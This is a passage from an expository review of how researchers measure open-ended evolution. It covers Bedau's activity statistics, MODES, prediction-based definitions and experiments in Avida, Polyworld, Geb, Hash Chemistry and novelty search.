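Suppose a population contains four genotypes over six steps. P is present from the start, Q appears at step 2 and dies out after step 3, R appears at step 3, and S appears at step 6. The limits for new activity are 3 and 4.

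| Step | P | Q | R | S | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | – | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | – | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | – | 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3.67 | 1.33 |

Q dies at age 2, so it never adds to new activity. P's counter keeps rising for as long as P survives, even if nothing else evolves.

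### A shadow run in which survival is random

Some components last through luck. To estimate how many, Bedau and colleagues gave each simulation a neutral shadow, a second run without natural selection. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduces, with the same chance of mutation, and whenever one dies, a random member of the shadow population dies too. A genotype can still last a long time in the shadow, but not because it is useful.

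The shadow helps to set $a_0$. Young components are relatively more common in the shadow and old ones in the real run, so the two age distributions cross. Beyond the age where they cross, a component is more likely to have survived because it is useful than by chance. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish applied the method to a simulated ecology, with counters based on population size instead of age. This gave a threshold of 50 individuals, whereas earlier studies of the same model had used an arbitrary 10.

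The researcher also subtracts the shadow run's activity from the real run's. If the example's shadow run had a mean activity of 3 at step 6, only 0.67 of the real run's 3.67 would count as adaptive. Without mutation, a single genotype would survive forever in both runs, and the difference would correctly be zero.

The long-term trends then place a system in one of four classes:

| Evolutionary activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
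|---|---|---|---|
| None | bounded | zero | zero |
| Unbounded but uncreative | bounded | zero | unbounded |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded |
| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded |

Bedau added the uncreative class after the 1998 paper, so the class at the bottom is numbered 3 in some publications and 4 in others. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents that Actively Process and Transform their Environment*, Channon also counts a system as unbounded if its mean activity grows without limit while new activity stays positive. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) describes this classification, sometimes called the "ALife Test", as the best method available, although few researchers use it.

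In 1998, only the fossil record was in the unbounded class. Nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They used two datasets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals.

The fossil record is an awkward standard, however. Recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, so diversity appears to have grown faster than it did. Standish also pointed out that one supercontinent broke up into six continents during this period. If the number of species on a continent is proportional to its area to the power 0.3, and species rarely cross between continents, six equal continents would hold $6^{0.7}$, or about 3.5, times as many species as one continent of the same total size. The breakup may therefore explain some of the growth in diversity that put life in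 the top class.

### Passing the test with a dull system

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models to see how little a system needs to pass. The first that arguably passed has a 256 by 256 grid of "hosts" that never change, each with a string of 32 bits. One parasite species starts in the middle, matching none of its host's bits. Parasites spread to neighbouring hosts, sometimes with a one-bit mutation, and a newcomer replaces a resident if it matches the host at least as well. Over 50 runs, average diversity kept rising and new activity stayed positive until Maley stopped the program with half the grid full.

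Maley wrote that nobody would accept this as open-ended evolution. The variety came from filling a map the programmer had supplied, and the results would never surprise anyone. The pass was also generous, because it relied on Maley's extrapolation that new activity would overtake the shadow's. New activity was still lower than in the shadow when the runs ended, though it was rising while the shadow's was falling.

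Channon criticised how the test uses the shadow and revised the test to correct for chance for each component individually. Stout and Spector then tried and failed to get deliberately unlifelike systems past the revised test. With simple fitness functions, they found a trade-off between producing new components and keeping old ones. The revised test therefore seems harder to pass with a trivial system, though one set of failed attempts can't show that no such system would pass.

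The statistics can also miss real adaptation. In another of Maley's models, the hosts evolve defences against the parasites. When a useful mutation spreads, the other side adapts to it and the mutation stops being useful. Selection therefore makes components short-lived, and a measure based on age undercounts them. Maley suggested counting young components that spread faster than chance would allow.

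Another problem is that the researcher has to choose the components in advance. A count of cell types, for instance, would not include the first multicellular body. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected such an event to show up indirectly, for example as a burst of new cell types. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* adds that the statistics can't show whether new components build on earlier ones. A workshop that keeps inventing unrelated gadgets could get the same score as one whose inventions each make the next possible.

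Lists of requirements have a similar weakness. In 2019, Hintze presented a simple evolving program that he claimed satisfies every requirement proposed until then for open-ended evolution. He concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) welcomed the call for precise definitions but defended open-endedness as a subject in its own right. If Hintze's claim is correct, either the requirements leave something out or open-endedness is less remarkable than most researchers assume.

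### The MODES toolbox

In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, and think most attempts to classify systems as open-ended or not have been unproductive. They measure four properties separately, so an experimenter can see which ones a modification improves.

Some researchers replaced the shadow run with a filter for lineages that persist. The program records the genomes present at some moment, waits a fixed number of generations, and keeps only those that still have descendants. This is easier than running a shadow, which requires the programmer to find every point where selection acts and make the choice there random.

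In a well-mixed asexual population of $N$ organisms without selection, it takes $2N$ generations on average until all organisms descend from a single member of the original population, or 2,000 generations for 1,000 organisms. If the waiting time is much shorter than this, many lineages pass by luck. Selection shortens the time needed, but some lineages always pass because of drift. Dolson and colleagues accept this because drift is part of evolution.

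The program also finds each genome's informative sites by disabling one position at a time and checking whether the organism's fitness changes. It ignores the other positions and then calculates:

- **Change:** the number of persistent genomes that were not in the previous record.
- **Novelty:** the number of persistent genomes that were not in any earlier record.
- **Complexity:** the largest number of informative sites in any persistent genome.
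- **Ecology:** the Shannon entropy of the persistent genomes, which is higher when there are more kinds and when they are more equally common.

Suppose the persistent genomes are A and B in the first record, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third. Change is 1 in both the second and third records. Novelty is 1 in the second but 0 in the third, because A was already in the first. A population that cycles between old forms therefore shows change without novelty. The entropy of the third record is 1 bit if A and C are equally common, and 0.47 bits if A makes up 90% of the population.

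Counting informative sites keeps useless extra length from raising a genome's score, but it can also lower the score of robust designs. If an organism has two copies of an essential instruction, disabling either one may do no harm, so neither copy counts. Dolson and colleagues suggest disabling several positions at once to reduce this problem. They also hope to add a measure of major transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular bodies.

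*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* argues that MODES suits only specific systems and that some of its measures make sense only in Avida, a world of self-copying programs. This seems too strong, because Dolson and colleagues also applied MODES to bit strings evolving under a fixed fitness function, where measured change correctly fell close to zero in some conditions. Soros also adapted an early version to Chromaria.

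Soros used it to compare normal Chromaria runs with controls that removed the minimal criterion, the creation of new opportunities, or the creatures' control over their own interactions. Dolson and colleagues consider the results strong evidence that all three are necessary for change and novelty in Chromaria. Soros had to adapt the measures to Chromaria, distinguishing species by colour and measuring complexity by the number of elements in a creature's network, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from Avida.

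### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Their definition has no components or lineages. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be organisms, game strategies or proofs, and an observer tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's prediction error, or loss, for artifact $T$ after seeing the artifacts up to $t$. The system is novel if there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict:

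$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions. Suppose a program adds one random digit to a list at every step and prints the whole list. The observer remembers every digit, and the loss is the number of digits still unknown.

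| Steps seen so far | Unknown digits at step 40 | At step 80 | At step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| 30 | 10 | 50 | 130 |

The loss rises along each row, so the program is novel, and falls as you move down each column, so it is learnable. If the program instead replaced the whole list at every step, printing 40 new random digits at step 40 and 80 at step 80, it would still be novel, because later lists would be harder to predict. But it would not be learnable, because knowing the earlier lists wouldn't help. Hughes and colleagues give a similar example, a television that keeps switching to channels unrelated to the previous ones. Ordinary static is not novel, because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

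The program that keeps its list satisfies the definition although it only accumulates random digits, so a dull system can satisfy it too. Hughes and colleagues answer that the choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. A person who doesn't care about the digits would not choose to predict them. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves the hard question of what is interesting to the observer.

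Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer's knowledge and memory. New aircraft designs might be novel to a mouse but not learnable, and learnable but not novel to an alien who already understands aerospace engineering. An engineering student could find them both novel and learnable. Someone reading a series of increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles would find it open-ended only until they began to forget the earlier ones.

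Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players because people learn from its play, yet later versions still surprise and beat them. Clune considered Go too limited to lead to general intelligence. The two views are compatible because a system can be open-ended within a narrow domain. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues adopted the same definition for their work on safety in *Position* (2026) because it suits machine learning, but noted that it makes novelty subjective.

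### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper on random Boolean networks starts from a mathematical result about undecidability. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm can always answer it correctly. According to the paper, earlier work proved that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in a class of systems with infinitely many possible states.

The experiments use networks of 100 on/off switches, in which each switch's next setting depends on other switches. An ordinary network of this kind has $2^{100}$ states and follows fixed rules, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. The paper's metric, $\Omega$, combines the length of each cycle with the time a run spends in it. $\Omega$ is zero if the network stays in one cycle or if it produces noise that never settles into any cycle. It rises when a run keeps entering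 different cycles that last for a while.

The simulations covered 1,000 networks at each level of connectivity, and each network ran for a million steps. Ordinary networks scored close to zero. When connections were sparse, networks that occasionally changed from one set of rules to another did best. But these rule-changing networks also scored almost zero when their connections were unevenly distributed and their switches updated at random times.

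These results provide little evidence about undecidability. Anyone could in principle predict an ordinary network by running it until it repeats, and the altered networks differ from it partly because they add randomness. For the main comparison, the researchers also chose the settings at which each mechanism scored highest overall. They present $\Omega$ as an indicator of one aspect of open-endedness, and acknowledge that a network with a fixed set of switches can't capture the appearance of new kinds of variables.

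*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, a 2025 paper on artificial ecosystems, lists compression-based measures alongside MODES. Compression detects regularity because repetitive patterns take up much less space once compressed. But random noise hardly compresses at all, so it would score as the most complex possible output if compressed size were the only measure.

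Many researchers still design measures for their own systems. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, studied patterns that copy themselves across a grid, and recorded how many of 30 runs got going, how large the copied patterns became, and how many different kinds had appeared. Larger patterns evolved when competition was somewhat local and the program scored each pattern separately. The number of kinds was highest when the program scored competitors as a pair about 40% of the time. The best version therefore depends on whether size or variety matters more. Horiguchi and Sayama multiplied the three results into an overall score, but said this was not a rigorous method.

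Stepney and Hickinbotham argued for studying the mechanisms that make a system open-ended instead of trying to measure open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree. The two aims are hard to separate in practice because testing a proposed mechanism requires some way of telling whether it makes a system open-ended.

### Why no finite run can prove unboundedness

Bedau and colleagues call a statistic $f$ unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time:

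$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{\sup f(t)}{t} > 0$$

This criterion is strict enough to count diversity as bounded even when it grows without limit. If diversity grew with the square root of time, it would reach 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, but its ratio to time would shrink from 0.01 to 0.001 and continue towards zero.

The limit also depends entirely on what happens after any run has ended. If two systems behave identically for a million steps before one levels off, no measurement from those steps can tell them apart. On a real computer the answer is known in advance, because memory is finite and a program without outside input must eventually repeat an earlier state.

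The number of species on Earth is limited too, since it can't exceed the number of molecules on the planet. Maley therefore proposed judging a system only during its growth phase, before it approaches the limits of its space and energy. Hughes and colleagues similarly let a system count as open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

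Dolson and colleagues recommend testing whether a curve is flattening by fitting several mathematical models to the data and checking whether the best one has an upper limit. They warn against judging by eye. Biologists have used this method on bacteria in a laboratory experiment that has lasted more than 60,000 generations, and the bacteria's fitness best matches a curve with no upper limit. This is better evidence than a visual impression, but it is still an extrapolation, and two curves that fit the same data almost equally well can diverge later.

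### Measures that assume survival

Activity statistics count persistence, so survival is part of what they measure. An innovation adds to new activity only if it lasts until age $a_0$. A search that discarded each result after using it to reach the next would score poorly, however inventive it was. The filter in MODES similarly counts a genome only if it leaves lasting descendants.

These statistics are particularly awkward to apply to novelty search because of its archive. If the researcher counts archived solutions as existing, they never go extinct and their counters rise until the program stops. If the researcher counts only the current population, many of those solutions may disappear before their counters reach $a_0$. The same run could fall into different classes depending on this choice.

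The observer-based definition doesn't require artifacts to survive. A program could delete each one as soon as the observer had seen it and still be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues describe learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, but the two are only loosely similar, because learnability is a property of the whole sequence and removes nothing from it. ANNECS doesn't require survival either, since a solved course still counts after POET retires it.

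Prediction loss would therefore be a fairer measure than evolutionary activity for comparing survival and novelty as drivers of innovation. But it is also biased if a search selects artifacts because they surprise the same observer that later scores them. An experimenter would need to score both kinds of search with an observer that neither one used.

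## What long runs of digital ecosystems show and why they level off

Some artificial worlds imitate natural selection more closely than Chromaria or POET do. Their organisms compete for space, food or processing time, reproduce when they can, and die. Many of these worlds descend from Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs. Christoph Adami says in *Digital Evolution* that his own system, Avida, would not have existed without Tierra. In most of these worlds, some measure of progress rises for a while and then levels off, and researchers disagree about why.

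### Avida and the rewards for simple functions

In Avida, each organism is a short program that copies itself into a nearby cell and replaces any organism already there. The copying is imperfect, so the organisms mutate. They also compete for processing time, because a program that runs faster reproduces faster. Researchers can choose certain calculations and speed up the organisms that perform them, which puts Avida somewhere between a world without goals and one with an ordinary fitness function.

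*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used these rewards to study how a complicated ability evolves. The ability was a logic function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms could build it only from NAND, a logical operation that outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. A function that required $n$ NANDs multiplied an organism's speed by $2^n$, so the simplest functions doubled its speed and EQU multiplied it by 32.

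Each population started with 3,600 copies of an organism that could reproduce but couldn't perform any logic function. When EQU and eight simpler functions all earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 did, even though these populations produced almost twice as many genotypes. Lenski and colleagues also tested every case in which one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations in these tests, so no particular simpler function was essential.

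Surviving and competing with neighbours wasn't enough for organisms to evolve EQU when it was the only function rewarded. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, far below 46%. Rewards for simple functions helped because they preserved parts that EQU could later use. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

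That organism differed from its parent by a single mutation. The parent carried an earlier mutation that had destroyed its NAND function and more than halved its fitness. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the earlier mutation, EQU disappeared. A rule that deleted every organism much less fit than its parent would therefore have blocked this route to EQU, although other populations evolved it by other routes.

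This experiment also had a ceiling, because it rewarded no function more complex than EQU. Once organisms could perform all nine functions, as they eventually did in the traced population, they could increase their fitness only by copying themselves more efficiently.

### Polyworld and natural selection without rewards

Polyworld has no list of rewarded abilities. Its creatures see a row of pixels, and their neural networks control how they move, eat, mate and attack. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) asked whether natural selection makes these networks more complex or whether drift alone would.

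Ten simulations with natural selection each ran for 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations. Each had a twin run in which survival and reproduction were random, like the neutral shadow used with the activity statistics.

To measure the complexity of a network's activity, they used

$$C(X) = H(X) - \sum_i H(x_i \mid X - x_i)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of the whole network, which is higher when its activity is more varied. Each term in the sum is the part of one neuron's activity that can't be predicted from the others. If three neurons switch on and off independently at random, the complexity is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If all three always do the same thing, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If two are random and the third is on only when exactly one of those two is on, it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Complexity is therefore higher in networks whose neurons behave differently but still depend on one another.

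For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. The first creatures couldn't sustain their numbers, so the population had to improve or die out. Complexity then levelled off, and at around step 7,000 the matched runs without selection overtook the runs with it. Towards the end, average complexity was about 0.275 with selection and 0.33 without it.

Yaeger and colleagues concluded that the creatures had evolved a way of living that was good enough. Most further mutations would have made them worse at it, so selection kept their networks roughly as they were. The random twins kept drifting because they were not under selection.

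*How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) supports this explanation with evidence about behaviour. Food grew in two patches at opposite ends of the world. By about step 4,000, the creatures under selection had mostly settled in the patches, in proportion to the food in each, and they changed little after step 7,000. Creatures in the random twins never settled this way, so their more complex networks did not make them better adapted. Extra neurons used no energy in these runs, so the energy needs of a bigger brain can't explain the plateau either.

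Yaeger also tried selecting creatures directly for complexity, which rose to about 0.9. Most of these creatures spent much of the run turning in tight circles and ignoring food. A search can thus produce complex networks without useful behavior, so relying on any single measure of progress can be misleading.

Yaeger and colleagues' statistical evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because they counted differences in both directions but used a cutoff that gives a 5% error rate for only one. The actual error rate is therefore 10%. But the gap persisted from about step 8,000 to the end, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

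They concluded that selection always drives changes in complexity at the scale of a species, but not always upwards. Miconi (2008) argued in *Evolution and Complexity* that the growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as a passive trend. The two views are compatible, because selection could push many lineages toward more or less complexity while the overall trend still looks passive.

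### Geb, program soups and Flow-Lenia

Channon's Geb has one of the strongest formal claims to open-endedness. Its creatures have neural networks and compete without a fitness function. According to Yaeger, before Channon's 2001 results nobody had observed an artificial system with the kind of growing evolutionary activity found in the fossil record. Geb reached the highest class of the activity statistics, but according to the O'Reilly article, all such worlds were clearly still far from nature. Observers could see creatures learn to chase one another or grow faster, but little else that was exciting.

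In 2019, Channon tested whether Geb's most complex individuals would become more complex if he relaxed the world's limits. Complexity still levelled off when he increased only the size of the world, which limits the population, or only the number of neurons allowed. When he increased both together, complexity kept rising as far as he tested, but only with the logarithm of these limits. If that trend continued, each doubling of the limits would add the same amount of complexity, so great complexity would require an enormous world.

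Program soups start before anything can reproduce. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas et al., 2024) filled a soup with random programs and repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result and separated them again. The programs could overwrite their own code and each other's. Self-copying programs arose without any fitness function and spread through the soup. A survival criterion can therefore emerge without a programmer writing one, because programs that copy themselves overwrite those that don't. Self-copying is only one innovation, though, and its appearance doesn't show how many more would follow.

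*Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a world of flowing matter in which creatures are patterns that hold together. Matter carries parameters that influence how it moves and act as a genome. When matter with different parameters enters the same grid cell, one set of parameters takes over, and the set that arrives with more matter is more likely to do so. A creature can therefore grow by converting another creature's matter.

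In the basic version, the total amount of matter never changes. In another version, creatures constantly lose mass and must replace it by eating food or converting other creatures. Plantec and colleagues called this need a minimal criterion and expected it to encourage evolution. They ran each version five times for 500,000 steps.

Parameter diversity rose faster at first in the version with food but levelled off sooner. In the basic version, it was still growing steadily at the end. The version with food had higher evolutionary activity until Plantec and colleagues corrected for the total amount of matter. With that correction, its average activity was lower than in the basic version, although the two were similar by the end of the runs.

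This result counts against the idea that adding a survival requirement reliably produces more innovation. However, it doesn't compare survival with no survival, because creatures in the basic version can also lose all their matter to others. The diversity measure may also overstate innovation, since parameters can take any value and mutations may keep spreading them further apart without producing new behaviour. The number of different parameter sets present at once levelled off quickly at every mutation rate.

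### Hash Chemistry and the edge of the grid

In Hash Chemistry, patterns compete to copy themselves across a grid, and a score computed from each pattern's structure decides which one wins. Horiguchi and Sayama found that pattern size plateaus in this world, and then identified the cause. On grids up to 300 cells wide, the average pattern stayed at two or three cells, even in runs of 20,000 steps, ten times as long as the earlier ones. New kinds of pattern kept appearing, however, so counting them would have shown continuing innovation despite the plateau in size.

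On grids at least 320 cells wide, giant patterns took over in 50% to 70% of runs. The program chooses competitors by picking two occupied cells at random, so a pattern that fills a share $q$ of the occupied cells enters a contest with probability

$$1-(1-q)^2$$

A pattern with 1% of the cells has about a 2% chance of competing, while a pattern with half of them has about a 75% chance. Larger patterns therefore have more opportunities to copy themselves and grow.

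This feedback doesn't depend on grid size, so it can't explain why small grids had no giants. Horiguchi and Sayama suspected the edge, which cuts off any part of a copied pattern that extends beyond it. They joined opposite edges, so a pattern leaving on one side re-entered on the other. Giants then arose in 29 of 30 runs, including those on small grids. These runs were shorter, and there were only five for each grid size, but the contrast is large enough to make the edge a convincing cause.

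Removing the edge didn't lead to endless innovation. Once a pattern took over, it grew to fill about 65% of the grid, then stopped. Its success depended less on the score than on how much space it occupied.

### Possible causes of a plateau

A world may run out of possible organisms, as Polyworld's random twins did. Their genomes had a fixed length, and by about step 10,000 each bit was on roughly half the time, so further mutations only shuffled the bits. But the populations under selection hadn't run out of possible networks, because they stopped at less than a third of the complexity that Yaeger reached by selecting for it directly. In Avida, a population tried around ten million of the roughly $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible genomes of the ancestor's length. Any shortage was of useful genomes that evolution could reach through ancestors able to reproduce.

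A fixed world could also stop innovation, because organisms adapt to it and then have nothing new to respond to. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* by adding parasites to Avida. A host had to perform at least one logic function to obtain resources, but a complex function earned no more than a simple one. A parasite could infect any host with which it shared a function, and it took 80% of that host's processing time. Selection therefore favored hosts that switched to functions the parasites couldn't perform.

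| Parasites in the hosts' world | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| None | lowest, with EQU in 0 of 50 populations |
| Coevolving with the hosts | highest, with EQU in 17 of 50 populations |
| Coevolving, then removed halfway through | between the first two |
| A fixed mixture taken from an earlier run | between the first two |
| A changing mixture replayed from an earlier run | between the first two |

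The fixed mixture shows that a richer world helps even if it doesn't change. The replayed mixture changed over time but didn't respond to the hosts. Both produced less complexity than coevolution, in which the hosts' own adaptations altered the threat they faced.

This is some of the best evidence that survival can drive innovation. In the earlier Avida experiment, EQU evolved only when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions. Here, hosts evolved it without extra rewards for difficult functions, because doing something new helped them avoid infection. But the experiment can't show that the process would continue indefinitely, since EQU was again the most complex function available.

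The explanation that organisms stop improving once they are good enough overlaps with the explanation that their world is fixed. Avida's hosts could live by performing the simplest function until parasites made that dangerous, and Polyworld's creatures could live by staying near food because the food patches never moved. The difficulty of survival may matter too. As Polyworld's population shrank towards its minimum, the program reduced the energy that every action used and sometimes extended creatures' lives. A harsher world might have forced them to develop further or killed them all.

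Coevolution can itself stall in what Ficici and Pollack (1998) called a mediocre stable state, in which both sides stay mediocre. Avida's hosts and parasites could have alternated between two simple functions forever. Zaman and colleagues found that this didn't happen because the parasites retained a kind of memory. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, so they could still infect host types that had become rare, and a host that returned to an old function was no safer than before.

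To test this explanation, the researchers kept only one successful mutant at each step of the contest. This removed most of the parasites' diversity and the advantage of infecting earlier hosts. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In this world, at least, the parasites had to stay diverse as well as evolve for complexity to keep rising.

The runs may also have been too short. In three of the ten Polyworld simulations with selection, complexity began to rise again after step 20,000, apparently because a better strategy had appeared and spread. If the runs had ended at that point, all ten would have shown a plateau. Yaeger thought that more of them might have made the same jump with more time. In small Hash Chemistry grids, by contrast, running the program ten times as long did not change the size of the patterns. Extra computation helps only if improvements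 remain and the population can still reach them.

### What a flat curve can reveal

A successful run can show that something is possible. If a single population evolves EQU, then mutation and selection can produce it under those conditions. A plateau shows much less, because many causes can produce the same curve.

In Polyworld, complexity levelled off both with and without selection, but for different reasons. Under selection, a successful way of living had spread through the population. In the random twin runs, which had no selection, the genomes had become as varied as their fixed length allowed. These reasons could not be inferred from the two average curves alone. Among individual creatures, complexity was concentrated around one level under selection but widely spread in the twins. The creatures' behaviour around food and a separate run that selected for complexity further supported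 these explanations.

Changing the simulated world is a more direct way to find a cause, but one change can alter several things. A larger Hash Chemistry grid holds more patterns, requires more computation and has less edge in proportion to its area. If Horiguchi and Sayama had only enlarged the grid, they might have attributed the giants to the extra computation. They could trace the effect to the edge because they also removed the edge without changing the grid's size.

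Relaxing one limit can also mislead researchers if another limit hides the effect. The size of Geb's world affected complexity, but complexity still levelled off when Channon enlarged the world without allowing more neurons. The cause of POET's plateau is also uncertain, since the enhanced version changed more than the terrain. To identify the cause of a plateau, researchers may therefore have to relax the suspected limits both separately and in combination, and the computing time adds up quickly when each run takes days.

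## Experiments that replace survival with novelty or interestingness

Creatures in worlds such as Polyworld and Geb have no goal beyond surviving and reproducing, and in most of these worlds innovation levels off. Many researchers concluded that the worlds needed to be more detailed and lifelike. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed selecting for novelty directly, and argued that open-endedness does not require adaptive competition. Researchers have since built searches that favour whatever is new, whatever people like, or whatever a language model judges interesting.

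### Novelty search in mazes and on two legs

In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting parents. Fitness search favoured robots that finished close to the goal, novelty search favoured robots that finished somewhere new, and a control gave every robot a random score. All three used NEAT to evolve the robots' neural networks, with the same settings, a population of 250 and up to 250,000 trials per run.

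| Selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Average trials needed | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal, so fitness search kept getting stuck in them and did no better than random selection. In the medium maze, novelty search found simpler networks than fitness search did, with about 25 connections on average compared with 67.

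In their 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley tested how much these results depend on how behaviour is described. Recording a robot's position 200 times per trial, instead of only at the end, made no significant difference. Dividing the finishing positions into only 16 areas made the search about three times slower. But when they described behaviour only by the robot's final distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, two robots that finish equally far from the goal count as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of it, so the search can miss a stepping stone.

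Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Novelty search rewarded a new way of falling over as much as a new way of walking. Over 50 runs, its best walkers still averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for fitness search, and its best single walker covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that novelty search does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one, and suggested using an objective for that.

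When they removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search had therefore depended heavily on the walls to prevent such trivial behaviour. The threshold they introduced in 2010 for staying inside the maze also prevents it, by different means.

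These experiments are strong evidence against ranking robots by their distance from the goal. They provide less evidence about survival, because none of the three conditions used a threshold. Every robot in an enclosed maze stays inside it, so a threshold that required only this would let all of them reproduce. The result would probably resemble the random selection control, which solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs. Such an easy threshold would be a poor substitute for novelty search here, although a more demanding one might do better.

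### Evolvability without pressure to adapt

Novelty search still selects robots for being different. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) removed that pressure too, to see whether evolvability could rise anyway. Their abstract model resembles the one in the later extinction experiments, where evolvability is an organism's inherited chance of moving to a neighbouring niche. In the simplest version, 40,000 organisms drifted for 3,000 generations without selection.

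The average evolvability of the population did not change, but the average per niche rose. Suppose eight organisms with an evolvability of 0.04 remain in the starting niche, while two with an evolvability of 0.09 have each reached a distant niche. The average over the ten organisms is 0.05, but the average over the three niches is

$$\frac{0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09}{3} \approx 0.073$$

Someone who surveyed the niches would conclude that evolvability had increased, when the more evolvable organisms had simply spread further.

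In a second version, the population grew from a single organism. Each organism had two offspring, but a niche could hold only five organisms, and the program discarded any that arrived at a full niche. Selection within a niche was random. This time the average over the whole population rose, because lineages that changed niche more often kept finding empty niches with room for their offspring. Lehman and Stanley would not have expected a rise if every niche had been full from the start, so the advantage lasts only while there are empty niches to fill.

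They found the same effect in maze robots evolved with NEAT, where a robot's niche was the part of the maze in which it finished. Evolvability rose significantly higher than in a control that assigned robots to niches at random. The effect therefore depended on robots that behaved differently being more likely to find a free place, not just on the number of places being limited.

Organisms in the second version die constantly, although the title suggests that survival is irrelevant. They die because they arrive late, regardless of how well they perform. A lineage does best by going where others have not been, so the rule rewards novelty without measuring it. The experiment measured only how varied a robot's mutants were, so the robots may not have become any better at navigating.

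Selection for survival can also increase evolvability. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found that this happened in two ways in self-replicating programs. Some lineages reached genomes whose mutations helped them readapt to environments they had already met, and higher mutation rates helped with entirely new ones. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced bacteria to switch back and forth between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short, repetitive stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked like a switch between the two. Pressure to adapt can therefore produce evolvability, though the 2013 models show that evolvability can also arise without it.

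### An archive in place of death

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is one of the best-known quality-diversity algorithms. It divides the behaviour space into a grid and keeps at most one solution in each cell. The program repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its solution and tests the offspring. It places the offspring in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution. Otherwise it deletes the offspring.

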